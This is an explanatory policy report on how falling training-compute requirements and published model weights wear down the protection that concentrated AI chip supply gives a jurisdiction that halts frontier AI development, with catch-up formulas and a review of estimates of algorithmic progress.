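# How algorithmic efficiency and open-weight models erode the protection given by concentrated AI compute

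## What concentrated compute protects and how the protection can erode

"Compute" is the computing power that developers use to build and operate AI models. Advanced models need enormous amounts of it, supplied by specialised chips that only a handful of companies can make, and most of those chips are in the United States. Because of this concentration, many people who work on AI policy see chips as the most practical thing for a government to control. The concentration matters particularly to a halting jurisdiction, meaning a state or group of states that has stopped the most advanced AI development on its own territory. Such a halt achieves little if someone abroad continues the work, and scarce chips are the main reason they might be unable to. That protection weakens as training a model of a given ability takes less compute each year and as some developers publish finished models that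 anyone can download.

### Training a model and running it

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers train a network by repeatedly running data through it, comparing its output with the desired output, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run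 and modify it.

Developers spend so much on training because more compute has produced more capable models. Measurements known as scaling laws show that a network's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together, and the models at the frontier (the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date) have tended to be those trained with the most compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that training compute for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. Better chips explain only part of this growth. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, and developers made up the difference by buying more chips.

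A rough calculation shows why they need tens of thousands of chips. The usual yardstick is the H100, from the American company Nvidia, which performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If it sustains 40% of that, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. That is ten times the training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so developers normally put them in one data centre with very fast links.

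Running the finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Serving millions of users does take thousands of chips, but a person who wants one working copy needs only the small cluster.

### Who makes the chips

A hardware chokepoint is a stage of the chip supply chain with so few suppliers that a state can restrict access to it. AI chips depend on several such stages. Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. These companies mostly don't manufacture the chips they design. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to etch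 the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. The fast memory that sits beside the processor also comes from a handful of suppliers.

China's attempt to build its own supply chain gives some idea of how restrictive these chokepoints are. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its *Geopolitics of AI* pages that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory that figure could be around 1% by 2028.

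The chokepoints lie in several countries, though, which limits the leverage of any one country. The United States can forbid Nvidia to sell, but it needs Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation to keep lithography machines and finished chips from everyone else. A jurisdiction that halted AI development and quarrelled with its allies over the halt would have much less leverage than the locations of data centres suggest.

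### From concentration to leverage

According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

The argument that these figures give leverage over outsiders rests on three claims. The first is that large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and occupy a building that covers the area of several football fields. Some sites could still escape notice underground or inside other industrial plants, and satellite images don't show what the computers in a building are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking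 chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres.

A state can also cut off supply. Chips are physical objects, each can do only so much work at a time, and whoever holds one can refuse to let others use it. Algorithms, data and trained models have none of these properties. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues use the case to show how poorly controls work on things people can copy.

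The last claim is that outsiders who lose access to compute cannot soon build an equivalent. New semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature, as Barnett points out, so a country starting from nothing will not catch up within the life of a typical policy.

Together these claims are fairly strong, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought they might even make an international agreement unnecessary. If strong export controls preserved the American lead and very strong security kept model weights from leaking, the United States could control frontier development through domestic rules alone, "at least in the short term". A year later Scher and colleagues, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted,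 without enforcement elsewhere, the next actor might take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough judgements rather than calculations, but both periods are shorter than a 72% share would suggest.

Part of the explanation is that an outsider needs only enough chips for one training run, however many the leader has, so the number of chips it holds matters rather than its share of the total. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One per cent of that is 200,000, enough for six or seven training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, on Epoch AI's figures, so the amount outside any given state can grow even while it shrinks as a share of the total.

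### The erosion argument

The argument that this protection wears away has six premises.

1. Training a model at the frontier takes a large cluster of specialised chips.
2. The halting jurisdiction and its partners hold most such clusters and can keep others from quickly building equivalents.
3. The training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls every year.
4. Outsiders keep some compute of their own.
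5. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them almost for free and run them on far less hardware than training took.
6. Some developers beyond the jurisdiction's reach publish their weights.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the protection on the day of the halt. Premises 3 and 4 describe the training route, in which an outsider who could not have built a frontier model when it was new later becomes able to build its equal. Premises 5 and 6 describe the download route, in which an outsider gets such a model without training anything. Together, the premises imply that control over compute delays the spread of an existing capability but does not prevent it.

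How long the delay lasts on the training route depends on two numbers. Let G be the factor by which the training compute for some capability exceeds what an outsider can muster, and let g be catch-up progress, the yearly factor by which the least training compute needed for an already reached capability falls. If the outsider's own compute stays constant, the wait in years is ln G / ln g. Barnett cites estimates of catch-up progress from 3 to 60 a year, a range so wide that it matters more than almost anything else in the calculation:

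| Compute shortfall (G) | Wait if g = 3 | Wait if g = 10 | Wait if g = 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 500-fold | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |

If the outsider's compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, the waits in the 100-fold row shorten to 2.3, 1.4 and 0.9 years. The formula leaves out skilled people and data, which may hold an outsider back longer, and it assumes that the compute required keeps falling at a steady rate. Sastry and colleagues say it is unclear how long such trends will last or what their limits are.

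Premise 3 is also the one that a halt might affect. Researchers find more efficient methods partly by running experiments, which take compute. A halt would therefore slow the erosion of its protection if most of the progress comes from the large clusters it would idle, but not if most comes from experiments that need little compute or from laboratories abroad.

Better methods for distributed training, which splits one run across many separate sites, could also undermine Premise 1. They would let an outsider do without the single large cluster that inspectors know how to find. This would weaken the protection even if training never got any cheaper.

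Downloading a model involves no comparable wait. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and an outsider has the capability the day someone posts them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But someone has to train a model before anyone can download it, and once a halt is in force, new weights can come only from developers outside it or from thieves who copy a closed model that already exists inside it.

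### Three kinds of outsider

Evidence about erosion is easy to misread without knowing which outsider it concerns. A rival state with large clusters is short of chips only by comparison with the leader. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, which is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Yet at the rate assumed above, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks if its chips worked together as well as Nvidia's do. Training that takes less compute would help such a state, but the state doesn't depend on it. Such a state is also the only one of these outsiders that could plausibly advance beyond the frontier as it stood when the halt began.

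A small actor that trains its own model, such as a start-up, a university group or a criminal organisation, has far less compute. Sixteen H100s, for example, cost about $500,000 in 2025, based on Scher and colleagues' figures. Running for a year at 40% of their peak, they would perform roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is one five-hundredth of the run above and puts their owner in the bottom row of the table. Chip controls hold this actor back for as long as the shortfall lasts, which depends on the pace of catch-up progress. A cluster of this size is also very hard to detect.

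Someone who downloads a model needs only the hardware to run it, so training costs and export rules for large clusters do not constrain them. They are limited to the best published model plus whatever cheap modification adds, which means their capabilities depend mainly on what better-equipped developers choose to release. When a rival state's companies publish their weights, they therefore pass that state's capabilities on to everyone else.

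### Two things the protection might mean

A government might want concentrated compute to keep a dangerous capability from existing anywhere outside its control, or to keep its own models better than anyone else's. Such a lead could help with defence, because a state with stronger models can look for weaknesses in its own software before outsiders with weaker models find them.

The same fact can be tolerable for preserving a lead but bad for containing a dangerous capability. If an open-weight model matches a closed one after four months, the closed developer has a four-month lead. But if the capability is help with building a biological weapon, containment has failed after four months, and permanently, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Similarly, a chip shortage in a rival state may preserve a lead for years while only delaying when the rival reaches any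 particular capability.

Sastry and colleagues use this distinction to answer the worry about efficiency. Cheaper training lets more actors reach a given capability (the access effect), but it also lets a fixed budget produce a more capable model (the performance effect), which benefits the actors with the largest clusters too. As long as larger runs keep producing better models, the most capable ones will still come from a few developers whom a state can regulate through their chips.

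This answer is reasonable for a state that regulates its developers and lets them continue. It is much less useful to a jurisdiction that halts development, because that jurisdiction has given up the larger training runs that would keep it ahead. Its lead cannot grow after the halt, and a rival state that is six months behind and keeps training at the same pace will catch up in six months.

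## Models of how capabilities spread as training gets cheaper

The access effect and the performance effect are the two halves of a simple model by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, who adapted it from earlier work on data efficiency. In the model, a developer spends some amount of money, i, on training. Hardware price-performance, f_h, converts the money into a number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance, meaning something directly measurable such as prediction error. Putting the two together gives what the authors call compute efficiency:

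performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, so the same money buys a better model each year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that hardware price-performance doubled about every two years and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months. Over four years, hardware would therefore cut the cost by a factor of 4 and algorithms by a factor of 40, or 160 together, which is close to the 200-fold fall in cost.

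### Why large investors get there first

Suppose a large company can spend 100 times as much on training as a start-up, and some capability takes the company's whole budget. Once efficiency has improved 100-fold, the start-up can afford that capability too, which is the access effect. But the company's budget now pays for the equivalent of 100 times as much training as before, which is the performance effect, and the company has probably found new capabilities that the start-up can't reach.

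New capabilities, including dangerous ones, should usually appear first among the largest investors and spread from there, but there are exceptions. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year. A specialised biological tool could therefore become dangerous in a laboratory that no compute regulator monitors.

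The basic model makes three simplifying assumptions: each actor's spending stays constant, everyone gets efficiency gains at the same time, and nobody uses a model someone else trained. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Both trends widen the gap between the leaders and other actors, but publishing a model's weights closes it at once for everything that model can do.

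Pilz and colleagues define the critical period as the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors, and much of their advice is about how to use it. They want leading developers to test their models for such capabilities and tell governments what they find. Governments could then restrict other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and pay developers to build defences with their stronger models. They also want developers to give trusted researchers controlled access instead of publishing weights, because publication ends the critical period immediately. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter account of the work by Heim and Pilz, adds that governments may sometimes have reason to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

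Defence is the weakest part of this plan. It works only where a better model helps the defender more than a slightly worse model helps the attacker, and the authors doubt this is true in biology. For example, a very good protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker predictor.

### Why cheap models might catch up anyway

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) starts from similar premises and concludes that the leaders' advantage eventually shrinks to almost nothing. In its model, a "meek" developer always spends $1,000 on a training run, while the leader starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold.

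The argument depends on a scaling law for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. With C as effective training compute (operations multiplied by the gains from better algorithms), the law they use is

L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. Halving the part above 1.7 takes almost 90 times as much compute, so it shrinks more and more slowly. The leader gets close to 1.7 first and then has little left to gain, while the meek developer keeps catching up.

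The gap between them therefore grows for a while and then closes. If h, g and s are the yearly factors for hardware, algorithms and the leader's spending, and α is the exponent 0.155, it peaks after

t = ln[ln(ghs) / ln(gh)] / (α ln s)

years, which comes to about 3.3 with these numbers. The gap in loss is then about 0.20. After ten years it is down to 0.09, even though the leader now spends some $340 million on a run and the meek developer still spends $1,000. After twenty years it would be 0.01, but the leader's run would cost more than $100 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy, so the assumed growth has to stop well before that. Gundlach and colleagues find that this matters little. If the leader's spending stops growing after five years, the gap follows nearly the same path.

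They also model a user with a fixed budget for running models rather than training them, and the gap closes much faster for this user. They estimate that the effective size of the model this user can run grows ninefold a year, and a model ten times larger corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute. But this user needs someone else to train the model and share it.

The paper's evidence for convergence is thin, as it acknowledges. On a commercial leaderboard, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) had nearly caught up with the best models at any price. This is evidence about the price of using models, not the cost of training them, since a company with a huge training budget can sell a small model at a low price. With parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing.

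The loss in the scaling law measures how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their conclusions hold for models that learn by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) or from data they generate themselves. They also note that a tiny difference in overall loss can hide a large difference in a particular skill, such as arithmetic, if only a few words in the text depend on that skill.

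### The assumption about returns

In both models, training gets more efficient for everyone over time, though only Gundlach and colleagues put a rate on it. The models reach different conclusions because they differ on whether more compute remains valuable to someone who already has a lot of it. Pilz and colleagues assume that it does, but accept that smaller actors would catch up if performance reached a ceiling or returns diminished quickly. For instance, software that reads handwritten digits has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so more compute brings no useful improvement. In their Meek Models argument, Gundlach and colleagues in effect treat AI in general as a case of this kind.

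*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include all three from Meek Models, derives the conditions under which the gap closes. If the performance measure has an upper limit, the gap always closes eventually, because both developers approach the same limit. If the measure has no limit, then under mild conditions on the shape of the curve, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. Log log C grows so slowly that squaring compute from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP raises it by only 0.69. If each tenfold increase in compute adds one point to performance, a leader whose compute grows faster gains points faster, and its lead widens indefinitely.

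The difficulty is that people can often measure the same capability on a scale with an upper limit or on one without. For example, the share of one-hour programming tasks that a model completes cannot exceed 100%, but the length of task that it completes half the time has no upper limit. In chess, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so more computing power doesn't help against human players, but it can still help one program beat another.

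Fogelson and colleagues use slightly different growth rates from the earlier paper in their projection, where a developer with a fixed budget follows the leader's path at 55% of the leader's speed. Ten years after the two were level, the fixed-budget developer would match what the leader had four and a half years earlier. Its lag in years would have grown the whole time, even if both developers by then scored close to 100% on tasks of a given length. A government that looked only at test scores could therefore wrongly conclude that the leader's advantage had vanished.

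The right measure depends on what the government fears. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that for some dangers, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, most of the harm may come from crossing a fixed threshold. Other dangers, such as those that grow with the number of targets an attacker can hit or the speed of an attack, may have no ceiling, and a developer with more compute could keep an advantage. They conclude that where performance is bounded, export controls on chips delay a rival's capabilities but do not cap them permanently.

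Gundlach and colleagues call the years in which large developers are far ahead a "governance window", because regulators can then concentrate on a few companies. They raise the possibility that a safety-minded organisation could best use the window by investing very heavily, to gain more time for safety research before everyone has similar systems. This strategy is almost the opposite of a halt, and it depends on the organisation using its lead for safety. They also warn that small groups could use the same years to accumulate power.

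### How long an outsider waits

On either view, outsiders eventually reach any capability that already exists, as long as methods keep improving and the outsiders can learn them. The formula for how long this takes, which gave the rough waits in the opening section, is easy to derive. Let C₁ be the training compute that the capability took when it first appeared, C₂ the training compute that the outsider can afford, and g the yearly factor of catch-up progress. After t years, the capability takes C₁/gᵗ. The outsider can train it when that has fallen to C₂. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

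t = ln(C₁/C₂) / ln(g)

In this example, C₁ = 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and C₂ = 10²⁴ FLOP. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, the larger run would occupy about 145,000 H100s for 100 days. The smaller run would occupy about 80 H100s for a year, and those chips would have cost roughly $2.5 million in 2025. The ratio C₁/C₂ is 500, and its natural logarithm is 6.2.

| Catch-up progress per year (g) | Wait with fixed compute | Wait with a fixed budget in money |
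| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 10 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 20 | 2.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 60 | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |

The last column applies to an outsider with a fixed budget rather than a fixed number of chips. If the compute that a dollar buys grows by a factor h each year, the outsider can afford C₂hᵗ after t years, and the wait becomes ln(C₁/C₂) / (ln g + ln h). The table uses h = 1.36, which Fogelson and colleagues take from a study of data-centre chips. At that rate, compute per dollar doubles every two and a quarter years. Cheaper hardware shortens the wait by more than a year if catch-up progress is slow, but by only about a month if it is very fast. The wait may shorten less for an outsider under export controls, which might have to pay smugglers or use worse chips.

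The formula also implies that those controls gain a government less time when training gets cheaper faster. A measure that cuts an outsider's compute tenfold adds ln 10 / ln g years to the wait, which is 2.1 years if g is 3 but less than seven months if g is 60.

### What a halt changes

Pilz and colleagues mostly assume that the leaders keep training, so any conclusion about a jurisdiction that stops is an inference from their model. A leader that stops gains nothing more from the performance effect, while the access effect continues wherever people still develop better methods, so outsiders get closer to the leader's now fixed level of capability.

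The dispute about returns matters much less once the leader stops, because an outsider then catches up when its effective compute equals what went into the leader's last model, whatever the shape of the returns. Suppose the leader in the Meek Models calculation stops after five years, when it is spending 580 times as much as the meek developer. If hardware and algorithms keep improving at the same rates, the meek developer catches up 4.7 years later, still spending $1,000 a run. If the leader had continued, the meek developer would have kept getting closer without catching up. The dispute matters again only when someone passes the old frontier, because the value of that new lead depends on the returns to compute beyond it.

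Pilz and colleagues briefly discuss a pause that several leading developers agree on. They think it would probably work only while few actors have the dangerous capability. During a long pause, the access effect would give more actors that capability. Stopping them might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and the researchers say even that might not fully control the spread.

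A halt also weakens the defensive plan, since the leader no longer gets better models to defend itself with. But it keeps its chips, and if the halt covers only training, it can run far more copies of its existing models than a small outsider can. Pilz and colleagues mention this advantage for leaders near a performance ceiling, and a halted leader is in a similar position. More copies could help search software for weaknesses, but they would help much less with finding a cure for an engineered pathogen if none of them is good enough to do it.

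The outsiders may slow down as well, because some of their progress comes from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does its own research and also picks up the leader's methods, at a rate proportional to the gap between them. After the leader halts, the gap narrows and the follower has less to pick up. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. It needs 12 months to catch up, twice as long as it would at an unchanged pace.

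Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. The 81% results from that fit, so neither figure is evidence about any real country. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size depends on how much the follower actually relies on the leader. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, Gan's model gives 4.4 months instead of 12.

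Catch-up progress could speed up or slow down after a halt. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight compute caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, so a halt that leaves researchers plenty of chips for experiments might not change g much. Scher and Thiergart expect that AI systems may take over algorithm research relatively early, because it is mostly intellectual work with quick feedback. That would raise g for anyone who still had such systems and was free to use them for this research.

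### Cheaper training and higher spending

Efficiency might also protect the leaders by encouraging them to spend more. Epoch AI makes this case in an essay written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, and predicts that developers will need more chips. Many commentators had concluded that developers would need fewer, because V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models.

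Some who agree with that prediction cite the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource such as coal leads people to use more of it. Epoch AI considers this a poor guide, since most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total consumption. The effect of cheaper AI on spending depends on how readily AI can replace other things that people pay for, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, a fall in the price of AI increases use so much that AI's share of total spending rises, while below one the share falls.

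Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect efficiency gains to increase spending on AI compute. Better methods make a very large training run more worthwhile because the resulting model will be more capable. Cheaper AI services can also replace other inputs, especially human labour. This spending grew more than a thousandfold during a period when the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, so efficiency gains do not always reduce spending. These figures do not show how much of the growth was due to efficiency, since investors would also have spent more because AI products were improving.

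Computing in general followed a less steady path. American spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000 as prices collapsed, then fell as a share of GDP even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI attributes the decline to market saturation, since someone who has a phone gains little from a second one. It expects AI to avoid saturation for as long as new models can do new kinds of work.

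Under a halt, domestic developers cannot respond to better methods with larger frontier runs, so the rebound in training disappears there. Spending on running existing models could still grow for some years as businesses find uses for them. But Epoch AI accepts that efficiency would reduce spending if AI were "largely a finished product", and a halt would legally make it one within that jurisdiction.

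The rebound continues abroad, where it now helps the outsiders. If the outsider in the worked example also triples its spending every year, its wait falls from 4.4 years to 2.5 when g is 3, and from 2.4 years to 1.7 when g is 10. Some of the money might come from investors who can no longer fund frontier training at home. Chip controls would still matter, because extra money shortens the wait only if the outsider can buy compute with it.

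### What the models need from measurement

None of these models can predict when a real capability will spread. Pilz and colleagues describe their graphs as conceptual and make no claim about the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues use numerical estimates, but their result is sensitive to them. With an older estimate of the scaling exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the leader's advantage peaks after about ten years rather than three.

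The waiting time depends most on g, which has to fit the capability and model size in question. A rate measured on text prediction may not apply to programming or biology, and a rate from small models may not apply to large ones. The formula also assumes that the outsider can use each new method immediately. Fogelson and colleagues point out that secrecy could greatly slow the progress that developers share. Their long-run result still holds as long as shared progress doesn't stop altogether, but the long run may then be much longer than any halt.

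Other omissions make the formula's waits too long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two ways to get more capability without a correspondingly large training run. A developer can give a finished model more inference compute for each problem, or can use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Estimates of g from released models may already include some of these gains, because their developers could have used both techniques. Adding a separate allowance for the gains could count the same progress twice.

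## Estimates from released models of how fast training requirements fall

The waiting-time formula requires a value for catch-up progress, and most attempts to estimate it use data on released models. Researchers need each model's release date, training compute and some measure of its capability. Release dates are public, but many developers keep their training compute secret, and most capability tests are useful for only a year or two before new models get nearly everything right.

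Researchers mainly use two methods. In the fixed-score method, they find the first model to reach some score on a test, then look for later models that each set a new low for the training compute used to reach it. On a logarithmic plot, the compute these models used should fall roughly along a straight line over time, and the slope gives the rate at which the requirement falls. If the first model took 10²⁵ FLOP and one released a year later took 10²⁴, the compute needed for that score fell tenfold in a year.

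The estimate depends heavily on the target score the researcher picks. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that, for image classifiers, moving from an easy score to a hard one could change the estimate by about a factor of ten. Early models might have needed almost any amount of compute to reach a hard score, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the improvement.

The regression method fits one equation to all the models at once, in which capability depends on training compute, release date and sometimes the developer. The coefficient on release date gives the improvement over time among models with equal compute, and the coefficient on compute converts that improvement into an equivalent saving in compute. According to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), this method avoids the need to choose a score, but it requires a lot of data and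 assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to hold exactly.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress concerns capabilities that some model already has. Efficiency gains at the frontier concern how much more this year's best methods could achieve with a large training budget than last year's could with the same budget. These gains are harder to measure because comparing the methods of 2020 and 2026 at 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, requires knowing what a run of that size would have produced in 2020. Nobody did one then, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller runs.

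Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He expects catch-up progress may be faster, partly because a follower can train on the outputs of a model that already has the capability. The follower also knows the capability is achievable, which the leader had to find out. After a halt, catch-up progress determines when outsiders match the halted developer's last model, while progress at the frontier affects how fast they move beyond it.

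### The historical baseline

The usual starting point is a rate of about threefold a year, which comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for over 400 language models and had enough information to use about 231, which came out between 2012 and 2023. Their measure of performance was loss on three standard collections of text. They took a scaling law in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and supposed that better methods make each parameter and each token worth more every year:

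L = A / (N e^(at))^α + B / (D e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which developers get better at using parameters and data. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two gains multiply, and the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of this equation and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute requirement halves every 6.1 months. Pooling estimates from different versions gives 7.5 months, which they report as about eight, or a factor of 2.8 a year. The uncertainty is large and grew between drafts, from a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months in the preprint (a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year) to a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months in the conference version (1.5 to 64 a year).

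The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or work through problems. It also ends before reasoning models appeared, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

If training requirements halved every 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023, the total saving would be 22,000-fold. But Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold saving, and say they have no compelling evidence that anyone can train an extremely small model to match a much larger one. The gains in the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) are also far smaller than that. The prospects of the actor with sixteen chips in the opening section depend on savings of this size.

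### One collection of scores, six answers

Loss on old text collections says little about whether a model can write software or solve scientific problems, and tests of those skills don't last long enough to show a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that

score = σ(s(C − D))

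where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, s is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the tests, the fit can compare models that have no test in common.

They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

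Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). If k is small, extra compute adds little capability, so better methods and data must explain more of the progress.

To find k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but had the same methods and data. Meta's Llama models suited them because Meta trained several sizes in each generation. Only three generations, with four models each, had enough data. They give an average k of 0.168, and with b rising by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, the compute requirement falls about sixfold a year. Other ways of analysing essentially the same data give very different answers:

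| Way of estimating the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed |
| --- | --- |
| k averaged over three Llama generations | 6-fold |
| k from Llama 2 only | 4-fold |
| k from Llama 3.1 only | 20-fold |
| k from all models together | 2.7-fold |
| One regression on compute and date | 20-fold |
| Fixed-score method, median of ten capability bands | 10-fold |

The 2.7 estimate is probably too low. Newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods, so fitting one line to all of them attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from methods. The researchers couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 gives such a high rate. They also put little trust in their fixed-score results, which ranged from 2 to 400 across the ten bands.

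They give an example of how that method can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that month to a full year would imply that the requirement falls by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. More likely, xAI used far more compute than it needed to.

Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to relate capability to the compute used in the final training run. Scher objects that excluding them makes no sense for catch-up progress, since outsiders can use existing models to train new ones. Including distilled models made little difference to the estimate, which was then about fivefold a year.

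### Scher's faster estimate

Scher used the fixed-score method on models from 2023 to 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, after correcting entries he thought were wrong, and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten tests. He fitted a separate line for each index score from 5 to 60, in steps of five. The weights in the last column are his own judgement of how much each line should count.

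| Index score | Yearly fall in compute needed | Record-setting models | Months covered | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 16-fold | 7 | 29 | 5 |
| 10 | 70-fold | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| 15 | 11-fold | 6 | 28 | 8 |
| 20 | 9-fold | 8 | 28 | 9 |
| 25 | 210-fold | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| 30 | 17-fold | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 35 | 26-fold | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 40 | 17-fold | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 30,000-fold | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 50 | 2-fold | 2 | 1 | 0 |
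| 55 | 11-fold | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 60 | 6-fold | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The median of these rates is 16× a year. The weighted mean, which Scher calculated on a logarithmic scale, is 57×, rounded to "60×" in his title. Scher doesn't fully trust either number. Taking other studies into account, he estimated catch-up progress at about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

One row greatly raises the weighted mean. At a score of 45, the fitted line falls roughly 300-fold in under seven months, which extrapolates to 30,000-fold over a year. Without that row, the weighted mean would be about 25. The median hardly depends on any single row, so it summarizes the table better.

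Other features of the method may push the rates up. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index, but the lines for the four lowest scores all start with it because the dataset has no usable entries for earlier, weaker models. Some of those models probably reached the lowest scores with less compute, in which case the lines start too high. The method also selects the model with the lowest estimated compute, so an underestimate for a single model can distort the trend. A few such errors led an early version of the analysis to give a rate of about 200-fold a year.

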